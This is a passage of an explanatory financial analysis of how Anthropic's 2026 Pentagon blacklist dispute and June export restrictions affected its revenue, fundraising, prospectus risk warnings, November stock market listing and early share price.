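Many customers were also worried about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted an early Anthropic investor who said companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. It also cited a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which reported that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10 percent. By October, engineering teams still accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, but their spending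 had fallen from its summer peak, which affected OpenAI too. Cheap Chinese models were a less likely cause, at least early in the quarter, because Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that they had no visible effect on the number of businesses paying either company. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

None of these writers blamed the blacklist, and the timing makes it an unlikely main cause. It would have had to leave sales unharmed in March and April, when the threat was greatest, and then reduce them in the summer, when lawyers were telling companies they could safely use Claude for civilian work. The blacklist may still have had a smaller, delayed effect on a few large contractors.

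### The June export restrictions

A separate government action makes the summer figures harder to interpret. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans, to comply with the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

This order interrupted sales much more directly than the blacklist did. A bank could ignore the blacklist and keep using Claude, but nobody could use Fable 5 after Anthropic switched it off. Companies that used the two models to find flaws in their own code suddenly lost that tool. Anthropic argued that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If it was right, its customers had an obvious replacement to try.

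The immediate loss was probably small. Anthropic's run rate was roughly $55 billion in June, or about $150 million a day. If, for example, the two new models had provided 10 percent of sales and half of that business had moved to older Claude models, Anthropic would have lost about $50 million for each week the new models were offline.

Anthropic could lose more business if customers' doubts last. Roytburg reported that David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, thought foreign customers might drift towards AI developed in their own countries. A German manufacturer with no American military work, for example, had little reason to leave Anthropic over the blacklist, but the June order showed that Washington could cut off such a company's access to a model without warning.

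The order came just before the quarter in which growth slowed, and it affected Fable 5, which Kharazian called a disappointment. He also attributed the model's data-storage rules to regulators. The government may therefore have contributed to the slowdown through its treatment of Fable 5, even if the February ban and the blacklist had little effect. A company that moved to OpenAI in July could have been reacting to the blacklist, the shutdown, the storage rules or the price, and the published revenue figures don't show which.

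## Whether investors were deterred before the stock market listing

Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 and a total of $119.5 billion around its stock market listing in November. It had raised a little over $60 billion in all the years before the blacklist. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, had warned in March that nervous customers and nervous investors could frighten each other until the company ran short of capital. The company did not run short, although investors might have paid more without the dispute.

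### Investors' reactions in March

Anthropic's investors tried in early March to end its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), Amodei discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Some investors also approached contacts in the Trump administration. The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban that covered all Pentagon contractors. They told Anthropic that they still supported it, but some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials. One person briefed on the talks called this "an ego and diplomacy problem".

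The investors worried about sales to businesses, which made up about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Some feared that companies would avoid Claude simply so that the administration would not target them. Rao described the same worry to the court a few days later.

The largest backers said very little in public. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy had declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Some of this silence was tactical. One investor thought speaking up might make things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence. A trade group that included Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon on 4 March to express concern, but the letter did not name Anthropic.

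For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic, and their opinions varied widely. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds expected no real damage because the Pentagon agreement was "really just one contract". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital predicted a "net positive", in which the company would lose contracts but gain millions of supporters. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. One of the six had recently sold their stake, but Mathews did not report why.

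Anthropic had about 270 other investors, and the larger ones mattered far more. Existing shareholders also have a reason to sound confident, since talking a company down lowers the value of their shares. New investments are better evidence of whether investors were deterred.

On the evening of 26 March US time, the day Judge Lin blocked most of the measures, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a listing that autumn and had held early talks with Wall Street banks. Anthropic's most recent valuation was still the $380 billion from February. Some of the talks probably took place while the Hegseth directive was in force, but they are weak evidence of investor confidence because a bank earns large fees from a listing and risks little by discussing one.

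Anthropic is not known to have raised capital in the four weeks between Hegseth's post and Lin's injunction, so investors apparently never had to decide whether to fund the company while all the measures were in force.

### The $965 billion round

On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which included the new cash. The Section 4713 designation was in force at the time, and the government was appealing against Lin's injunction. Iconiq and Lightspeed, which had tried to contain the damage in March, put in more money less than three months later, with Iconiq helping to lead the round. Other investors included Blackstone, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and the Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek.

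Capital became cheaper for Anthropic, although Rao had feared it would become more expensive. Investors got 7.9 percent of the company for $30 billion in February and 6.7 percent for more than twice as much in May.

Large cloud companies had previously promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. The remaining $50 billion in new commitments was still well above the February total.

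Investors did pay less for each dollar of Anthropic's run-rate revenue:

| Date in 2026 | Money raised | Valuation | Valuation divided by run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $30 billion | $380 billion | 27 |
| 28 May | $65 billion | $965 billion | 21 |
| 18 November | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion | 19 |

The November ratio uses Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run rate at the end of October. The November sum leaves out a private share sale and the extra shares sold through the banks.

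At February's ratio of valuation to sales, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.28 trillion in May, roughly $310 billion more than investors valued it at. The blacklist could account for part of that gap, but investors also usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows, because it becomes harder to keep doubling sales.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted that the May round had made Anthropic more valuable than OpenAI for the first time. Anthropic probably would not have overtaken OpenAI, which had an agreement with the Pentagon, if the blacklist had greatly worried investors.

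Lenders also seem to have been willing to finance Anthropic. On 21 August, six days before Lin's final judgment, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to complete a revolving credit facility, which lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again, larger than its target of roughly $10 billion. Lenders should be more sensitive than shareholders to the kind of danger Rao described, because they lose money if Anthropic cannot repay but gain nothing extra if it does very well. However, banks sometimes lend generously to win a company's other business, and Anthropic was about to pay several of them to run its listing.

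### The timing of the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. A confidential submission lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a company's plans before competitors can read them. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within two weeks of the announcement, but Quartz (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was still aiming to list as soon as October.

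Anthropic listed on 19 November, three to seven weeks later than if it had listed in October, which had only been the earliest date. No known report attributes the later date to the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September. The ruling could have contributed, since Anthropic would have been finishing the public version of its S-1 at the time, and lawyers would have had to update the warnings about the dispute. Waiting also let Anthropic include its third-quarter results, which it added on 2 November.

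OpenAI's plans slipped much further without any blacklist. It had once hoped to list in autumn 2026 and postponed this to 2027.

### What the prospectus warned

American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to the investment, called risk factors. They tend to list too many, because investors can sue if a company leaves out an important risk, but a company faces no penalty for warning about something that never happens. The inclusion of a risk is therefore weak evidence of how likely it is.

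About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1, which became public on 26 October, covered risks, according to Nolan. One was that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. An investor could easily have treated the Pentagon dispute as just one risk among many.

Besides the possible material loss of revenue reported by Business Standard, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended. It said customers might delay buying its products, decide not to buy them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

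The last of these had already happened in March, when customers held up deals by demanding the right to cancel. The S-1 warning is therefore better supported than many risk factors, but it does not show that such demands were still common in October.

A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle compared Anthropic's warning with the usual one from companies that sell to the government, which is that they could lose government business. SpaceX, for example, said in its filing that it could lose existing and future work if its relations with federal agencies worsened. Anthropic earned less than 1 percent of its revenue from government agencies, but warned that the government's attitude could affect its relationships with commercial customers and partners.

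Shareholders also had little power to make Anthropic settle. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, through a company they control. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can generally choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly against shareholders' financial interests. An investor who wanted the company to accept the Pentagon's terms would have had to persuade the founders or the trust. People who bought the shares accepted some risk of another such dispute.

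### The listing and the two share counts

The banks first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, but Anthropic set it at $83 on 18 November. About 980 million shares were sold, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). That matches the $81.3 billion total that *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) called a record. The previous record was $75 billion, set by SpaceX in June.

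A private sale at the same price raised another $26 billion from buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) gave a final total about $12 billion higher than the two sales combined. The difference equals 15 percent of the public sale, the usual size of the option that lets banks sell extra shares when demand is strong. Anthropic may not have kept all the money, because its S-1 allowed existing shareholders to sell in the offering.

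The shares opened on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, which was 34 percent above the offer price, and closed just above $97.

Reports that week valued Anthropic at from about $1.5 trillion to more than $2 trillion, and these figures are consistent. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) attributed the $1.5 trillion to Axios and called it a "fully diluted" valuation, which includes shares that do not exist yet but probably will, such as those promised to employees. At $83 a share, that valuation implies about 18 billion shares, which were worth just over $2 trillion at the opening price.

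Other reports counted only the shares that already existed. On 3 December, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion with the shares at $122.14. The same day, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) valued it at $1.57 trillion with the shares at $118.86. The $600 billion gap comes mainly from different share counts, since the prices are close. The French figure implies 18 billion shares and the Chinese figure about 13.2 billion.

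| Moment | Share price | Value using 13.2 billion shares | Value using 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83 | $1.10 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| Opening trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| First close, 19 November | About $97 | $1.28 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $1.60 trillion | $2.18 trillion |

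The larger share count, which includes promised shares, is better for comparisons with earlier rounds because private valuations normally include them too. On that basis, Anthropic's value rose by a little over half between May and the November offer, from $965 billion to about $1.5 trillion, including the new money.

### The share price since the debut

Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that the shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, so people who had bought at the offer price were losing money within four trading days.

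Financial journalists mostly linked the fall to the market and the company's structure. American share indexes had dropped to seven-month lows on the day of the debut because of doubts about AI. *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the listing had failed to revive enthusiasm for AI companies. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) cited Anthropic's governance and the supply of shares. A day later, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) suggested that a prominent analyst's warning and a rival backed by Nvidia were making buyers hesitate.

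The shares then recovered over six trading days, from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a record close of $121.04 on 3 December, according to Sina's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). The record close was 48 percent above the close on 24 November. The next morning the shares touched $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within the first 17 minutes of trading, as 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reported.

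Sina partly attributed these swings to the small number of shares available to trade. The 980 million shares in the public sale were about 7 percent of those in existence, so a small number of buyers or sellers could move the price a lot. About 2.3 billion shares had changed hands by 3 December, more than twice the number sold in the offering. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) expected the company to join the Nasdaq 100 index soon, and funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of Anthropic.

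### Whether the price included the blacklist

No analyst is known to have published a valuation that subtracted a specific amount for the blacklist. The research firm New Constructs gave the most pessimistic estimate, saying in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. That is less than a tenth of the value at the offer price, and no plausible loss of customers over the Pentagon dispute could explain so large a gap. At the other extreme, Canaccord's target of $135 a share was 63 percent above the offer price.

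Investors could still have allowed for the dispute without putting a number on it. Suppose they believed it had permanently cost Anthropic $2 billion a year in revenue, the low end of Rao's forecast. At 19 times revenue, that would reduce the company's value by $38 billion, or about 2.5 percent. A 5 percent chance of a new government order that halved the company's value would have the same effect. Either would take about $2 off an $83 share. The price fell by more than 10 percent early on its second day of trading, so nobody could detect a $2 discount from the share price alone.

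Anthropic priced its shares above the proposed range more than three weeks after investors could first read the warnings. Demand was therefore stronger than the banks had expected, even with the designation in force. But the banks knew about the dispute when they chose the range, and may have set it lower as a result.

Economists often measure how much a risk matters to investors by watching how the share price responds to unexpected news. They could not do this for the important court decisions of 2026, including the D.C. Circuit's 25 September ruling upholding the designation, because Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded. After that ruling, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the company said it was "considering all options". Anthropic went ahead with its listing. The full court's decision on whether to rehear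 the case could be the first major ruling in the dispute to come while the shares are trading.
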